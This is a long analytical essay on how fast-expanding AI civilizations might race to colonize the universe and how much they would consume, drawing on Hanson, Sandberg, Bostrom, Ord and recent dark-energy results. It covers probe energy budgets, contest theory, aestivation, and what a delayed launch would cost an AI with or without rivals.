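Meeting aliens might end the race sooner. Hanson and colleagues estimate that we could meet another expanding civilization in about 200 million to 2 billion years, and in their model each civilization stops expanding where it meets another. At 183 years per generation, that allows about 1 million to 11 million generations of short hops. Each civilization would end up with 100,000 to 30 million galaxies, far fewer than the billions otherwise within reach. Carlsmith thinks extremely rare life is a more natural explanation for the empty sky, in which case there may be nobody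 to meet.

### Choosing to be fast

If an AI has already decided to expand fast, having few generations won't slow it down. With good models of its engines, interstellar dust and its rivals, it could work out a winning strategy before the first launch and give it to every seed.

Hanson allows for two kinds of colonist. Some might inherit fixed habits, such as launching a certain number of years after they land. An evolutionary analysis could predict their average behaviour well, but not how they would respond to crowding or to different kinds of star. Others might want to win at any cost and calculate in detail how to do it, and they would adjust to both. With enough of these calculating colonists at the start, the frontier could look fully optimized without a long history of selection.

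Whether colonists race because of selection or by strategic choice affects whether they would ever slow down. After 90 million generations of selection, the frontier might consist of colonists that value racing for its own sake and continue even when it no longer brings them anything. An AI that treats speed as a means can stop when the prize is gone. It could also accept a slower race if it trusted its rivals to slow down too. Carlsmith notes that "locusts", which race for its own sake, would have no interest in such a deal.

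With only three or four generations, the original AIs' aims would probably still be in place when their seeds arrived. The division of the universe would then depend mainly on which AIs launched, when, and how fast their seeds flew. So competition can arise even among AIs that never mutate, provided each wants more stars and whoever arrives first keeps them.

### Frontier, territory and values

People who worry about burning the commons often merge three claims: that the fastest lineages will hold the frontier, that these lineages will own most of the settled universe, and that their aims will be worthless.

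The claim about the frontier needs the least support. Selection can make the claim true if lineages differ in speed, pass those differences on and make enough stops for the gaps between them to exceed those caused by random delays. Deliberate choice can do so in a single generation. In either case, the claim fails if some authority can hold the racers back.

To own most of the settled volume, the fastest colonists must also pull ahead early enough, defend what they reach, and leave settlers there. The first condition isn't very demanding, because about half of the reachable volume lies in the outermost fifth of the distance. In Hanson's 2008 account, a type of colonist's share of the interior depends on its share of the frontier multiplied by the fraction of stops at which it leaves settlers. Suppose one lineage makes up 90% of the frontier and leaves settlers at one stop in a thousand, while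 another makes up 10% and leaves them at one in a hundred. If their settlements then grow equally well, the smaller lineage gets 53% of the interior. Locusts that leave nobody behind would get none of the interior, although they might have stripped its resources on the way through.

The fastest lineages would have worthless aims only if better aims slowed colonists during the race and the slowdown added up to more than random delays. There would also have to be enough generations for selection to remove the colonists slowed by their aims, unless the AIs that set out already had worthless aims. Shulman argues that aims which can wait slow colonists very little.

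In the December 2025 talk *Transcript of Beren Millidge’s Keynote at The Post-AGI Workshop*, Millidge questions whether even fierce competition strips away everything of value. Plankton compete intensely for sunlight in an ocean with few obvious niches, yet no single species has replaced the rest. When one species becomes common, others gain by specializing against it. Millidge also argues that competition produced kindness, friendship and a sense of justice, because groups that cooperate and punish cheats do better than loners.

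Millidge's conditions for such values include roughly equal power, repeated dealings, good communication and reputations that others remember. These would be hard to find at the leading edge of a colonization wave, where neighbours may never deal with each other again and a lineage pulling away through empty space is hard for anyone behind it to counter. Hanson expects colonists at the edge to settle on nearly identical strategies, with anything like predators and parasites appearing only further back. The diversity Millidge describes therefore seems more likely in the interior.

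Carlsmith doubts that even a universe of locusts would have no value at all. Locusts would have to be extremely intelligent to build spaceships and outdo their rivals, and consciousness might come with any mind that can model itself. Carlsmith still thinks such a future could plausibly be very bad, and would rather prevent it than take the chance.

Carlsmith also lists ways good values could be a handicap even without locusts. Agents with good values might refuse to lie or steal, might stop to reflect on harms that a rival would ignore, and might need to protect frail biological humans. Shulman's strategy helps least with protecting humans. Eudaimonians can wait billions of years to create good lives in distant galaxies and lose almost nothing, but an AI that wants to spare Earth has to do so at the start of the race, when its rivals may be taking planets apart to build launchers.

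## How much of the universe a race would consume

Competing AIs could burn the commons in three ways. They could turn matter into energy to make their seeds fly faster. They could send more seeds than they need, to improve their chances of arriving first. And they could fight, or prepare to, which would destroy some resources and give owners a reason to use up the rest too early. Sandberg estimated in 2018 that the extra speed would consume surprisingly few resources.

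### The price of speed

In Sandberg's budget, an expander has a stock of matter of mass R and can convert any part of it into energy without loss. A share f becomes probes and the rest becomes launch energy, which comes to (1 − f)Rc². Launching the probes takes (γ − 1) times their rest energy, or (γ − 1)fRc². Setting the two equal gives

γ = 1/f and v = c√(1 − f²).

An expander that turns half its matter into energy launches at γ = 2, or 87% of light speed. Turning 90% into energy gives γ = 10, or 99.5% of light speed.

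If the aim is to reach every point in a sphere as soon as possible, the probes shouldn't all fly equally fast. Only the last arrival matters, so energy spent on reaching a nearby star early would do more good on a distant one. Sandberg therefore makes each probe's speed proportional to the distance of its target, ignoring the expansion of space, and lets the probes bound for the edge approach light speed. The energy per probe grows without limit near the edge, but so few targets lie there that the total stays finite. Half of the volume needs a γ of 1.64 or less, and only 1.5% needs more than 10. If u is a target's distance as a fraction of the sphere's radius, the average is

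mean γ = ∫₀¹ 3u²/√(1 − u²) du = 3π/4 ≈ 2.4.

About 42% of the matter can then become probes. Sandberg's report gives 27%, with a γ of 3.7, because the last step of its calculation omits a factor of one half from the energy formula.

The report also understates the mass of probes available per star. Sandberg counts 10²² stars in the reachable universe. One solar mass, converted and launched at γ = 3.7, would supply 5.4 × 10⁷ kilograms of probes for each of them, ten times the printed figure of 5.4 × 10⁶. With the corrected average γ, it would supply 8.4 × 10⁷ kilograms, or 84,000 tonnes. Both corrections mean the race would consume less, which strengthens Sandberg's conclusion.

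Lossless conversion is a bold assumption. An expander relying on captured sunlight instead would have the energy equivalent of about 1.3 × 10¹⁷ kilograms a year, or 6,700 tonnes for each of Ord's 20 billion reachable galaxies. If its probes had ideal brakes, a year of sunlight could still send more than a million 30-gram seeds to every galaxy at γ = 10. Sending one 500-ton seed to each galaxy would take 13 years of sunlight.

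### Why more energy stops helping

A probe has to stop when it arrives. The best conceivable brake is a photon rocket, which turns all its fuel into light. With one, the probe must set out with 3.7 times its final mass to stop from a Lorentz factor (γ) of 2, and with 19.9 times to stop from γ = 10. With an antimatter engine like the one in Armstrong and Sandberg's design, it would need about 190 times its final mass to stop from γ = 10.

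The launch must also accelerate the braking fuel. With an ideal brake, the matter used per kilogram delivered rises roughly as 2γ², while the probe's lag behind a beam of light shrinks by the same factor. The table ignores the expansion of space.

| γ at launch | Matter used per kilogram delivered | Lag behind light over a billion light-years |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.5 kg | 155 million years |
| 3 | 17.5 kg | 61 million years |
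| 10 | 200 kg | 5 million years |
| 100 | 20 tonnes | 50,000 years |
| 1,000 | 2,000 tonnes | 500 years |

Under the first-comer rule, a racer might use the resources listed in any row of the table. The sun's mass could deliver more than 3,000 seeds of 30 grams each to every reachable star at γ = 1,000, or one 500-ton seed to each at a γ of about 14. For light seeds, physical hazards would therefore limit speed long before the supply of matter did.

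One hazard is dust. Sandberg assumes that a probe can't survive an impact carrying more energy than the chemical bonds holding it together, about 66 megajoules per kilogram for diamond. That limits it to

γ = 1 + km/(m_dust c²),

where m is the probe's mass, k is the binding energy per kilogram and m_dust is the mass of the grain. Against a grain of 2.5 micrograms, a one-tonne probe could fly at a γ of nearly 300, but a bare 30-gram seed could manage only 13% of light speed. Typical interstellar grains are millions of times lighter than that, and if larger ones are as rare as older estimates held, braking is the tighter limit. Sandberg cites newer results that suggest a heavier tail.

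Sending spare probes helps only up to a point. If a probe expects to meet λ fatal grains on its route, its chance of survival is e^(−λ), so it takes about e^λ probes to get one through. That is about three probes when λ is 1, 22,000 when λ is 10, and 5 × 10²¹ when λ is 50. Only a narrow range of λ therefore separates routes that need fairly few probes from routes that are practically impassable.

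Gas is harder to avoid. At high speed, the thin hydrogen between stars strikes the probe as a beam of protons, delivering 46 kilowatts per square metre at γ = 2 and about 150 at γ = 3. Sandberg estimates that a one-metre cube would reach the melting point of iron at a γ of about 12, and a metre-long needle with a cross-section of one square centimetre would reach it at 96. The gas between galaxies is much thinner, so a probe would heat up less there.

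Sandberg acknowledges that a heavier probe can survive hitting the same grain at a higher speed, so in principle an expander could keep using more matter for thicker shields to go faster. Radiation and drag would eventually stop this. The most extreme ceiling Sandberg considers is γ = 10⁸, where light left over from the Big Bang would hit a probe hard enough to create new particles.

To find how far an expander must spread before it has enough fuel, Sandberg uses

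r = [3Nm(γ − 1)/(4πρ)]^(1/3),

where N is the number of probes, m is the mass of each and ρ is the density of usable matter in space. Because volume grows with the cube of the radius, r grows only as the cube root of γ. Launching at γ = 10⁸ takes matter from a region just 464 times as wide as launching at γ = 2.

This calculation holds the probe's mass fixed, although faster probes need more braking fuel. If ideal brakes are included, the mass needed to send a 30-gram seed to every reachable star at γ = 10⁸ rises to about three million solar masses. At Sandberg's density for our neighbourhood, that is the matter within some 560 light-years. With 500-ton seeds, it would be 50 trillion solar masses, equivalent to one reachable star in 200 million. Sandberg's conclusion that fast expansion would use up a very small part of what it reaches therefore still holds.

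*Homogeneous cosmology with aggressively expanding civilizations* (Olson 2015) models settlers who turn 1% to 5% of the universe's matter into radiation to power their civilizations after they arrive. To start the expansion, the founders need to launch only a single self-copying probe. Olson calls the estimates of later consumption "effectively pure guesses".

### Probes as lottery tickets

Once every rival's probes fly as fast as they can survive, chance decides who arrives first. One probe may hit a dust grain that another misses, or spend slightly longer braking. Sandberg compares extra probes to lottery tickets. Making more of them could use up any amount of matter, but he thinks sending them is rational only when rivals are already travelling at this maximum speed, or when so many probes are lost on the way that an expander needs spares.

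If every probe's arrival time is drawn independently from the same distribution, each probe is equally likely to arrive first, so a rival's chance of winning equals its share of all the probes sent. Economists have long used the same rule to study lobbying and lawsuits, with each side's chance of winning equal to its share of the total spending.

Suppose n equal rivals want a prize worth V, and each would otherwise use its resources for something it values. One more unit of spending raises a rival's expected winnings by V times the others' spending, divided by the square of everyone's spending. Each rival stops when that gain falls to one unit. If each spends G, the condition is V(n − 1)/(n²G) = 1, so

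G = V(n − 1)/n², and all of them together spend V(n − 1)/n.

Two rivals burn half the value of the prize between them, and ten burn 90%. Each of the ten makes an average net gain of 1% of the prize, whereas a peaceful division would have given it 10%.

Corchón's *The theory of contests* gives a more general version in which extra spending can be less effective. If a rival's chance depends on its spending raised to a power ε of 1 or less, total spending becomes ε(n − 1)V/n. An ε below 1 would fit a race in which each side's probes share the same risks, such as a dusty route or a design flaw, so that a second probe adds less to that side's chance than the first.

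Unequal rivals also burn less. If one of two contestants can get nine times as much value from a star as the other, together they burn resources worth a tenth of the star's value to the first. The weaker one commits little, so the stronger one doesn't need to commit much to beat it.

None of this applies to a "locust", which has no other use for its resources and so spends whatever it can.

### What the rivals can afford to burn

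The contest formula can't describe the first launch from our solar system. Two equal rivals would want to spend half the prize of about 10²² stars between them, but together they hold only one star and its planets. *Rent Dissipation When Rent Seekers Are Budget Constrained* (Che and Gale, 1997) finds that when rivals have limited budgets, losses robustly stay below the value of the prize, though total spending can understate the losses when bidders borrow. AIs at the start of a race couldn't borrow from stars that nobody had reached.

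If the first race burned the entire solar system, including Earth, the reachable universe would lose one part in 10²², a negligible share of its stars.

Losses would be large only if the racers used resources from each captured star to capture others. The amount destroyed would then depend on how many systems they used as launch sites and how much of each they could burn. In the table, every star counts as one solar mass, and the planetary share comes from the inventory of matter in *That is not dead which can eternal lie* (Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković, 2017).

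| What the racers burn | Share of the mass of all reachable stars |
|---|---|
| The whole solar system | 1 in 10²² |
| Enough to send a 30-gram seed to every star at γ = 10⁸ | 3 in 10¹⁶ |
| One entire star in each of 20 billion galaxies | 2 in 10¹² |
| Enough to send a 500-ton seed to every star at γ = 10⁸ | 5 in a billion |
| Every planet, moon and asteroid | 0.14% |

The third row roughly fits a race run on Armstrong and Sandberg's plan, with one launch site in each galaxy. If two rivals reached every galaxy at the same time and each burned a whole star there, the loss would double but still be tiny. Few unclaimed stars would be left after that launch, and as Shulman argued, using resources to win stars is no longer worthwhile once there are none left to claim.

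Only a race that launches from nearly every system would reach the last row. Hanson's frontier might do that eventually, but colonists in a hurry can't gather everything. In the earlier worked example, a colony leaves after 27 years. Even if it captured all the light of a sun-like star throughout, it would use only the equivalent of about two trillionths of the star's mass. It would also leave while its resources were still growing by about 50% a year, so it would ignore anything that increased them more slowly.

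Hanson's model implies a minimum growth rate below which colonists move on. Planets and asteroids, which machines can take apart within decades, would support that rate more easily than the gas in stars. A race that burned all the small, solid bodies and left the stars would consume about a seventh of one percent of the total mass but destroy every living world, so the size of the loss would depend on whether one valued mass or living worlds.

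Colonists who could turn a whole star into energy within a few years would consume much more of the universe. Sandberg's assumption of lossless conversion makes each launch feasible, but it also makes the mass of stars available to burn.

In 1998 the computer scientist Wei Dai asked whether lineages might burn only the borders between their territories, since they competed there, and leave the interiors mostly alone. In a mailing-list reply, *Re: Burning the Cosmic Commons* (1998), Hanson doubted that the interiors would stay untouched for long but said it would take a model to know.

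### Using resources too early

Sandberg's largest estimate of waste concerns when computation is done. A computer has to erase some information, at least to correct its errors. Erasing one bit releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature of whatever absorbs the heat. This minimum is called Landauer's limit. Space is now 2.7 degrees above absolute zero and cools as it expands. In about 1.4 trillion years it will reach its lowest temperature, 2.7 × 10⁻³⁰ degrees, set by faint radiation from the cosmic horizon.

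Sandberg and colleagues reasoned that a joule saved until the far future, when the universe is colder, could erase 10³⁰ times as many bits as a joule spent today. By that measure, the mass of Earth could then power more computation than the whole observable universe could now. They suggested that advanced aliens might be waiting for the universe to cool, and called this aestivation, after animals that sleep through hot summers.

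The full gain of 10³⁰ is hard to collect. They estimate that at the lowest temperature, a civilization the size of a supercluster would need 100 quadrillion years to get rid of the heat from erasing a single bit. In the version they call more realistic, the civilization computes at 10⁻⁸ kelvin, which space will reach in about 270 billion years. The gain is then a factor of about 300 million, far below 10³⁰ but still very large.

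Waiting also requires security. Sandberg and colleagues assume that the civilization has resolved its internal conflicts and can defend its territory. Competing AIs might meet neither condition, and an owner that expects to lose its store has a strong reason to use it now. Sandberg therefore warned in a 2018 report that early conflict could lose a factor of 10³⁰, even though the expansion itself uses few resources.

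*Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'* (Bennett, Hanson and Riedel, 2019) showed that this argument is based on the wrong resource. Erasure uses up negentropy, the gap between how disordered a system is and how disordered it could become. Erasing one bit of error takes one bit of negentropy at any temperature. The energy needed depends on the temperature of space only if the waste heat has to go into space.

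They illustrate this with two bodies, one hot and one cold. An ideal heat engine running between them can power the computer's erasures and put the disorder into the colder body, so nothing is released into the sky. The bodies gradually approach the same temperature. Today's universe is full of such temperature differences, for example between stars and planets, so a civilization could use them now without giving up anything later.

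A civilization gains by waiting only once it controls all the matter it can reach and has evened out every difference within it. After that, the sky is the only colder place left. The civilization would get the full gain if it waited for the sky to reach its final temperature, but almost nothing if it used each small drop in temperature as it came, because the number of bit erasures each drop allows is proportional to the square of its size.

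I find the rebuttal convincing about careful computing, but a race wouldn't be careful in this way. Bennett and colleagues say that pushing disorder into open space while space is still warm sacrifices part of the later bonus. A photon rocket braking at another galaxy does this, and so does an AI that burns a planet for launch energy. They also point out that computing faster creates more waste, because halving the time an operation takes doubles its waste from friction.

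Even if waiting for the cold era would let racers compute 10³⁰ times as much with the same matter, burning a millionth of it early and saving the rest would lose them only a millionth of what they could have computed. Their total computation would fall by a factor approaching 10³⁰ only if they used nearly all their matter early. That could happen if owners feared that others would take what they saved, but launching fast probes wouldn't cause it.

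The rebuttal gives another reason for an AI to expand. Ordinary matter that is useless as fuel could still be made into insulated containers that trap some of the radiation in space. As the universe cools, radiation trapped earlier would be hotter than radiation trapped later, and the AI could extract work from the temperature difference. Bennett and colleagues conclude that an AI in a cooling universe benefits from controlling as much matter as possible, including matter that looks worthless. An AI could therefore wait to use resources and still hurry to claim them.

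### Where Hanson and Sandberg disagree

Hanson and Sandberg could agree on how much energy each launch needs and still expect a race to burn very different amounts of the universe's resources. Sandberg attributes the difference mainly to how often colonists have to stop, but concedes that competition might lead even intergalactic settlers to adopt different strategies from the 2013 design, which uses few resources.

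Sandberg and Hanson also differ on whether colonists ever stop benefiting from more resources. Sandberg expects racers to gather nearby resources so they can travel faster, but to stop needing more once their probes reach the speed limit. Hanson's colonists can always use a surplus to make tougher seeds or longer hops, so a limit on flight speed doesn't limit the resources they can use.

In the 2008 essay, Hanson also assumes that the cycle from one seed to the next is destructive, meaning that nobody can quickly reuse what it consumes. Sandberg's launches destroy matter too, but only at a few sites. With short hops, similar destruction would occur at every system the frontier passed through.

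The disagreement therefore depends largely on unknown engineering facts, above all how far a small seed can fly through dust and still copy itself on arrival. Sandberg's estimate of what expansion would burn is the better guide if a seed can cross between galaxies. If it must rebuild every hundred light-years or so, Hanson's estimate is better, and most of the planets along the way could become fuel. Even if expansion itself uses few resources, Sandberg doesn't think it is safe to leave unregulated, because settlers who lose contact before agreeing on ground rules could still waste a great deal by fighting.

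## What a late launch costs an AI without rivals

An AI with the solar system to itself can launch whenever it chooses, so by waiting it loses only the resources that natural processes put out of reach in the meantime. *Astronomical Waste* (Bostrom 2003) estimates how much humanity loses for every second it delays settling space. The same calculation applies to any agent that wants to fill other star systems with something it values.

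### Lives lost per second

Bostrom's unit was the human life. The Virgo Supercluster, the collection of galaxies that includes our own, has roughly 10¹³ stars. On the estimates Bostrom used, a planet-sized computer powered by one star could perform 10⁴² operations a second, and a human brain performs 10¹⁷ or fewer. If computers can host minds like ours, the supercluster could run

(10¹³ × 10⁴²) / 10¹⁷ = 10³⁸

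of them at once. With lives of about a century, each century of delay therefore loses 10³⁸ lives. A century has about three billion seconds, so each second loses about 3 × 10²⁸ lives, which Bostrom rounds to 10²⁹.

For anyone who doubts that computers can host minds, Bostrom also made an estimate using biological humans. He assumed ten billion around each star, or 10²³ in all, which means that each second of delay loses over 10¹³ lives. Ćirković had earlier estimated the loss at 10⁴⁶ lives per century, but this assumed that settlers could use all the energy now being dissipated in the supercluster. Bostrom did not use that estimate because he wanted a lower bound.

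Despite numbers like these, Bostrom concluded that haste matters much less than the chance of never settling space. Galaxies last for billions of years, while any delay people could affect would last years or decades. If the supercluster stayed usable for just one billion years, a 1% chance of losing all of it would be as bad as a delay of 10 million years. It will probably last longer than that, so Bostrom says reducing the risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over 10 million years. On the same billion-year assumption, launching a decade sooner isn't worthwhile if it adds more than one in 100 million to the risk of failure.

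The stars in Bostrom's sum are all in our supercluster, which is so close that its galaxies will stay reachable for tens of billions of years. The loss he calculates from a short delay is therefore entirely time and energy that nobody uses. The expansion of space causes a separate loss by carrying much more distant galaxies out of reach.

### Galaxies lost per year

Light that leaves a year late never makes up the lost distance. On the comoving grid, a year of travel at today's scale covers one light-year, so the edge of the reachable universe moves inward by one light-year a year. Volume depends on the cube of the radius, so the fraction lost each year is three times the fraction by which the radius shrinks:

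3 / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, or about one part in 5 billion.

Ord translates this into about three galaxies a year, or thousands of stars every second, and gives these losses for longer delays:

| Delay | Share of reachable galaxies lost |
|---|---|
| 1 million years | about 0.02% |
| 10 million years | about 0.2% |
| 100 million years | about 2% |
| 1 billion years | about 20% |
| 10 billion years | about 80% |
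| 150 billion years | about 99.9999997% |

The first three rows are the yearly loss multiplied by the number of years of delay. Over longer delays the yearly loss falls, because each year of travel covers less of the grid as space expands. Ord's own parameters give a loss closer to 17% for a billion-year delay.

A slower craft loses fewer galaxies by launching late, but it loses almost exactly the same share of those it could have reached. A craft travelling at a fraction f of light speed can reach f³ of the volume that light can, whether it leaves now or in a billion years, so f³ cancels out of the ratio of the later volume to the earlier one. An AI limited to half the speed of light therefore still loses, for each year it waits, one part in 5 billion of the galaxies it could reach.

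Ord finds that this holds down to about 2% of light speed. A slower craft can't travel the roughly 300 million light-years over which the universe starts to look uniform, so its losses depend on where the nearby galaxies are. Below about 0.2%, it may never escape the Milky Way. The last row of the table also changes with speed, as a craft at 2% of light speed would lose access to everything outside the Local Group in about 80 billion years instead of 150 billion.

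### One month

Suppose an AI launches a month late, perhaps because it built its launchers without taking Earth apart. The edge of its reachable region moves inward by a twelfth of a light-year, and it loses

3 × (1/12) / 16.5 billion ≈ 1.5 × 10⁻¹¹,

or 1.5 parts in 100 billion. With about 20 billion galaxies in reach, that is still nearly a third of a galaxy. On Ord's range for the number of stars, it comes to between 15 billion and 1.5 trillion.

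These figures are averages. Gravity binds galaxies into groups and clusters that pass out of reach together, so the AI might lose nothing in a particular month, or it might lose a whole cluster.

The galaxies an AI loses by launching late are also the ones it would have taken longest to reach. Light leaving now reaches half of all reachable galaxies within 30 billion years and 99% of them within 100 billion. With Ord's parameters, light would take about 450 billion years to reach even the nearest of the galaxies lost to a month's delay.

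### Stars or shares

The loss is a third of a galaxy in absolute terms and 1.5 parts in 100 billion in relative terms. Which figure should guide an AI depends on what it gains by waiting and how it values additional stars.

Some gains from waiting apply to everything the AI will ever own, so they must be weighed against the share lost by waiting. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, rejects a "grand strategy of haste" for this reason. A year's delay is worthwhile if it raises the chance of a successful launch by one part in 5 billion, or improves what the settlers achieve in each galaxy by that much. Ord says an equal gain in speed would also justify the delay, though a third of that would be enough, because the volume reached depends on the cube of the speed. An AI that could manage only 99% of light speed today would gain by waiting up to about 150 million years for craft that could hold 99.9%.

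Christiano reached a similar bound in 2013 from the age of the universe, according to EA Forum's *Astronomical waste*. The universe is about 10 billion years old, so its value to settlers is unlikely to fall by much more than one part in 10 billion a year. The observed rates at which space expands and stars burn down roughly agree with that. A decade's delay would then lose about a billionth of the total. A 0.1% risk of catastrophe during the same decade would lose a thousandth in expectation, a million times as much.

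Other gains have a fixed size, and an AI that values every star equally would compare them with the number of stars it would lose by waiting. If it valued some favour to its makers as much as a million stars, it wouldn't delay its launch by a month to do it. It would lose at least 15 billion stars in that month, which would outweigh the favour even though it would still have 10²² left.

For an AI with diminishing returns, the share of resources lost by waiting matters even when the gain from waiting is fixed. If it valued each doubling of its holdings equally, it would lose about 2 parts in 100 billion of the value of one doubling by launching a month late. It would wait for anything it valued more than that. An AI satisfied with a single galaxy would lose nothing. Bostrom's argument assumes that at least a significant part of what is good keeps adding up as the number of lives grows, so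 it has little force for someone who thinks a trillion happy lives are hardly better than a billion.

An AI that launches a month late loses a negligible share of the universe. Concluding that it would accept the delay for a small reason also requires assuming either that the reason's weight grows in proportion to everything the AI owns or that the AI values additional stars less as it gains more.

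### Starlight wasted while waiting

A late launch also means that stars shine unused for longer in the galaxies that the AI does reach. The delay grows during the trip because the expansion of space widens the gap between the craft and where it would have been had it left on time. If a craft leaves a month late and holds its speed, it arrives late by one month multiplied by the factor by which space expands during the trip. For a galaxy that light reaches in 30 billion years, the delay is about six months.

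Losing starlight to a delay hardly matters to an AI that can use the mass of stars as well as their light. Ord notes that stars radiate less than 0.1% of their mass as light over their lifetimes. Dropping matter into a black hole turns 5.7% of the matter's mass into light as it falls in, over fifty times as much. The sun loses about seven parts in 100 trillion of its mass each year by shining, so an AI that planned to use the rest of that mass would lose very little by missing a month of sunlight. If it also planned to save its fuel for a colder universe, it would have no use for most of that light yet.

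An AI that could only collect starlight would care more about a delay. The sun has about five billion years left as an ordinary star, so each year of delay wastes about one part in five billion of its remaining light, roughly the same as the fraction of galaxies lost each year. The loss of starlight is proportionally smaller elsewhere, since the smallest stars burn for trillions of years and new ones will keep forming. A six-month delay would therefore waste a very small part of the total starlight.

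Bostrom's calculation counts the minds that a star's resources could support each second and treats every second without them as a loss, even when fuel isn't scarce. That is right if the number of lives depends on how long settlers occupy the stars. If it depends on the total fuel, and settlers can store fuel, a late start mostly delays those lives. An AI's attitude to wasted starlight therefore depends on its technology as well as its goals.

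### Impatience

The estimates so far assume that a star is worth as much to an AI in 30 billion years as it is today. Bostrom makes the same assumption about human lives, though he allows in a footnote that utilitarians may have to compromise on it if their actions could affect infinitely many people. The result changes completely if the AI is impatient, but that is a separate assumption, since an AI can want as many stars as possible without caring when it gets them.

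Economists usually model impatience with a constant discount rate, which lowers the value of a reward by the same percentage for each year of waiting. An AI that discounted by 1% a year would have almost no interest in other galaxies, because a star that took a thousand years to reach would be worth less than a twenty-thousandth of a star received today. The whole reachable universe would be worth only about 100,000 stars received today, assuming craft that travel at nearly light speed and about four stars per thousand cubic light-years, as there are around the sun.

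By launching a month late, this impatient AI would lose 0.08% of that value, the equivalent of about 80 stars. The patient AI would lose at least 15 billion stars, but the impatient AI's loss would be 55 million times as large as a share of total value. It would therefore be in much more of a hurry to launch, and would head for stars within a few thousand light-years.

The value an AI places on distant galaxies changes sharply over a narrow range of discount rates. At a rate of one part in a billion per year, a galaxy that takes 30 billion years to reach keeps about a ten-trillionth of its value, while at one part in 100 billion it keeps about three-quarters. Any rate high enough for a person to notice in daily life makes the distant universe irrelevant to the AI.

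Under hyperbolic discounting, the yearly rate instead falls for more distant rewards. An AI might, for example, divide the value of a reward t years away by 1 + 0.01t. It would treat next year's rewards like the AI with the 1% rate, but a star 30 billion years away would keep about one part in 300 million of its value. There are so many distant stars that they would still dominate its plans. Arriving six months late reduces their value by less than two parts in 100 billion, so this AI would have about as little reason to rush its launch as one that didn't discount at all.

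A deadline can also make an agent hurry, even if it doesn't discount the future. Bostrom considers people who care only about those alive now or certain to exist. They should put much more weight on speed than others should, since the people they want to help may die of old age before the benefits arrive. An AI devoted to particular living people would have a similar reason to develop medicine quickly, but not necessarily to launch probes quickly.

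Even an AI without rivals might face danger at home, which is another reason to launch early. If it had a one-in-a-million chance each year of being destroyed before its first launch, waiting a month would reduce its expected gains by about 8 parts in 100 million. That is over 5,000 times the loss from the expansion of space. But it could remove most of the danger by sending a few seeds to nearby stars, and then take its time launching the rest.

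### If dark energy is weakening

In his table, Ord assumes that the expansion of space will keep accelerating. That depends on w, the ratio of dark energy's pressure to its energy density. If dark energy is constant, w is −1. For any steady value between −1 and −1/3, acceleration continues and only a finite number of galaxies are ever within reach. Above −1/3, the acceleration would end, and the number of galaxies within reach would no longer be limited. Below −1, expansion would eventually tear everything apart, even atoms, in a "Big Rip".

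The current evidence for a changing w began with the Dark Energy Spectroscopic Instrument (DESI), which maps galaxies to measure the universe's expansion. *Probing dynamical dark energy with late-time data* (2026) reports that DESI's 2025 results, combined with data on the cosmic microwave background (light left over from the Big Bang), favoured a changing w by 3.1 standard deviations. Adding data on supernovae (exploding stars) gave between 2.8 and 4.2 standard deviations, depending on the catalogue.

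The highest of those figures has since come down. It relied on supernovae from the Dark Energy Survey, whose team then recalibrated them. With the new calibration, *Study of dynamical dark energy using DESI DR2 BAO* (Wang, Wang and Zhang, 2026) reports about 3 standard deviations, and between 2.1 and 3.7 across different catalogues and formulas for w. The survey's final analysis, *Constraints on Dynamical Dark Energy from Multiple Probes* (Abbott, Adamow and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.2 from the survey's data alone and 3.0 with everything combined. Leaving out the supernovae still gives 2.6, so the hint doesn't come only from errors in measuring their brightness.

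The apparent change in dark energy may come from an error elsewhere. *Cosmological Concordance in an Especially Opaque Universe* (2026) considers whether free electrons scattered more of the microwave background on its way to us than cosmologists usually assume. If they did, the background and the DESI data give no evidence that dark energy is changing, and the evidence stays below 2 standard deviations when supernova data are added. A changing w is still plausible, but the past year of work has made it somewhat less likely.

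The expansion of the universe is still accelerating, according to research reported by Lea (2026) in *Dark energy is still accelerating the expansion of the universe*. That research came after a team at Yonsei University in Seoul reanalysed supernova data in 2025 and suggested that the acceleration had already stopped.

Even with firm evidence that w has changed, we wouldn't know what it will do next. Most of these studies fit the formula w = w₀ + wₐ(1 − a), where a is the scale factor. The best fit of Abbott and colleagues has w₀ = −0.82 and wₐ = −0.63. If this fit held in the future, the acceleration would end in roughly nine billion years, when distances have grown by about 70%. But the formula describes the past. *DESI Dark Secrets* (2025) points out that extending a similar fit into the future sends w to ever larger positive values, and looks for physical models that match the same history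 without doing so.

*Evolving dark energy after DESI* (Gialamas 2026) analyses one such model, in which dark energy is a field whose energy is falling towards a minimum. It finds a 93.8% probability that the minimum is negative, in which case expansion would eventually reverse and the universe would collapse. That probability applies only within this model and depends on its starting assumptions, so it isn't the chance that the universe will collapse.

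If dark energy faded, an AI would lose less by delaying its launch. If the expansion of space continued but permanently stopped accelerating, a month's delay would only make each arrival later. Ord doubts that the AI's resources would become infinite, since most matter may decay before the AI reaches it and other civilizations would claim some of the rest.

If the universe were going to collapse, an AI would again face a deadline, but it would lose about as much from a month's delay as before. Suppose the end were 20 billion years away, and ignore changes in the size of space. The volume the AI could settle depends on the cube of the time remaining, and the time it could spend using each star also shrinks, so its total use of stars depends on the fourth power. A month's delay would then lose it 4 × (1/12) / 20 billion of that total, or about 1.7 parts in 100 billion. An AI that had saved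 its fuel for a colder universe would lose more, because the collapse would heat space up again before the AI had used any.

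## What a late launch costs an AI with rivals

If nobody else is leaving the solar system, an AI that waits a year to launch loses about one part in 5 billion of the galaxies it could have reached, but if it has a rival nearby, it could lose all of them.

Suppose two AIs leave our solar system at the same speed v, one later than the other by a time d. The early AI reaches a star at distance L after L/v years, and the late AI reaches it after d + L/v. The late AI therefore arrives second at every star and, under the first-comer rule, gets none of them. If they had left together, each could have expected about half, or 10 billion of Ord's 20 billion galaxies. The loss is the same whether the delay is a minute or a century. For a month's delay, it is over 30 billion times what an AI without rivals would lose by waiting the same month.

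This result assumes that both AIs' probes fly at the same speed and arrive on schedule, that the AIs want the same targets and have equal resources, and that nobody can take a claimed system by force. The loss is quite different when these assumptions fail.

### Making up lost time

A late probe can still arrive first if it flies faster. Sandberg gives the condition for a delay to be worth taking:

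L/v₁ > d + L/v₂,

where v₁ is the speed available now and v₂ is the speed available after waiting. Waiting a month for a craft that flies at 99.9% of light speed instead of 99% pays off for any target more than about nine light-years away. Over a billion light-years, a speed gain of about one part in a billion makes up for a whole year. *SETI in 2022* (2024), a review of research on the search for alien intelligence, reports a related argument by Smith that the first probe to reach a system might be the most advanced one.

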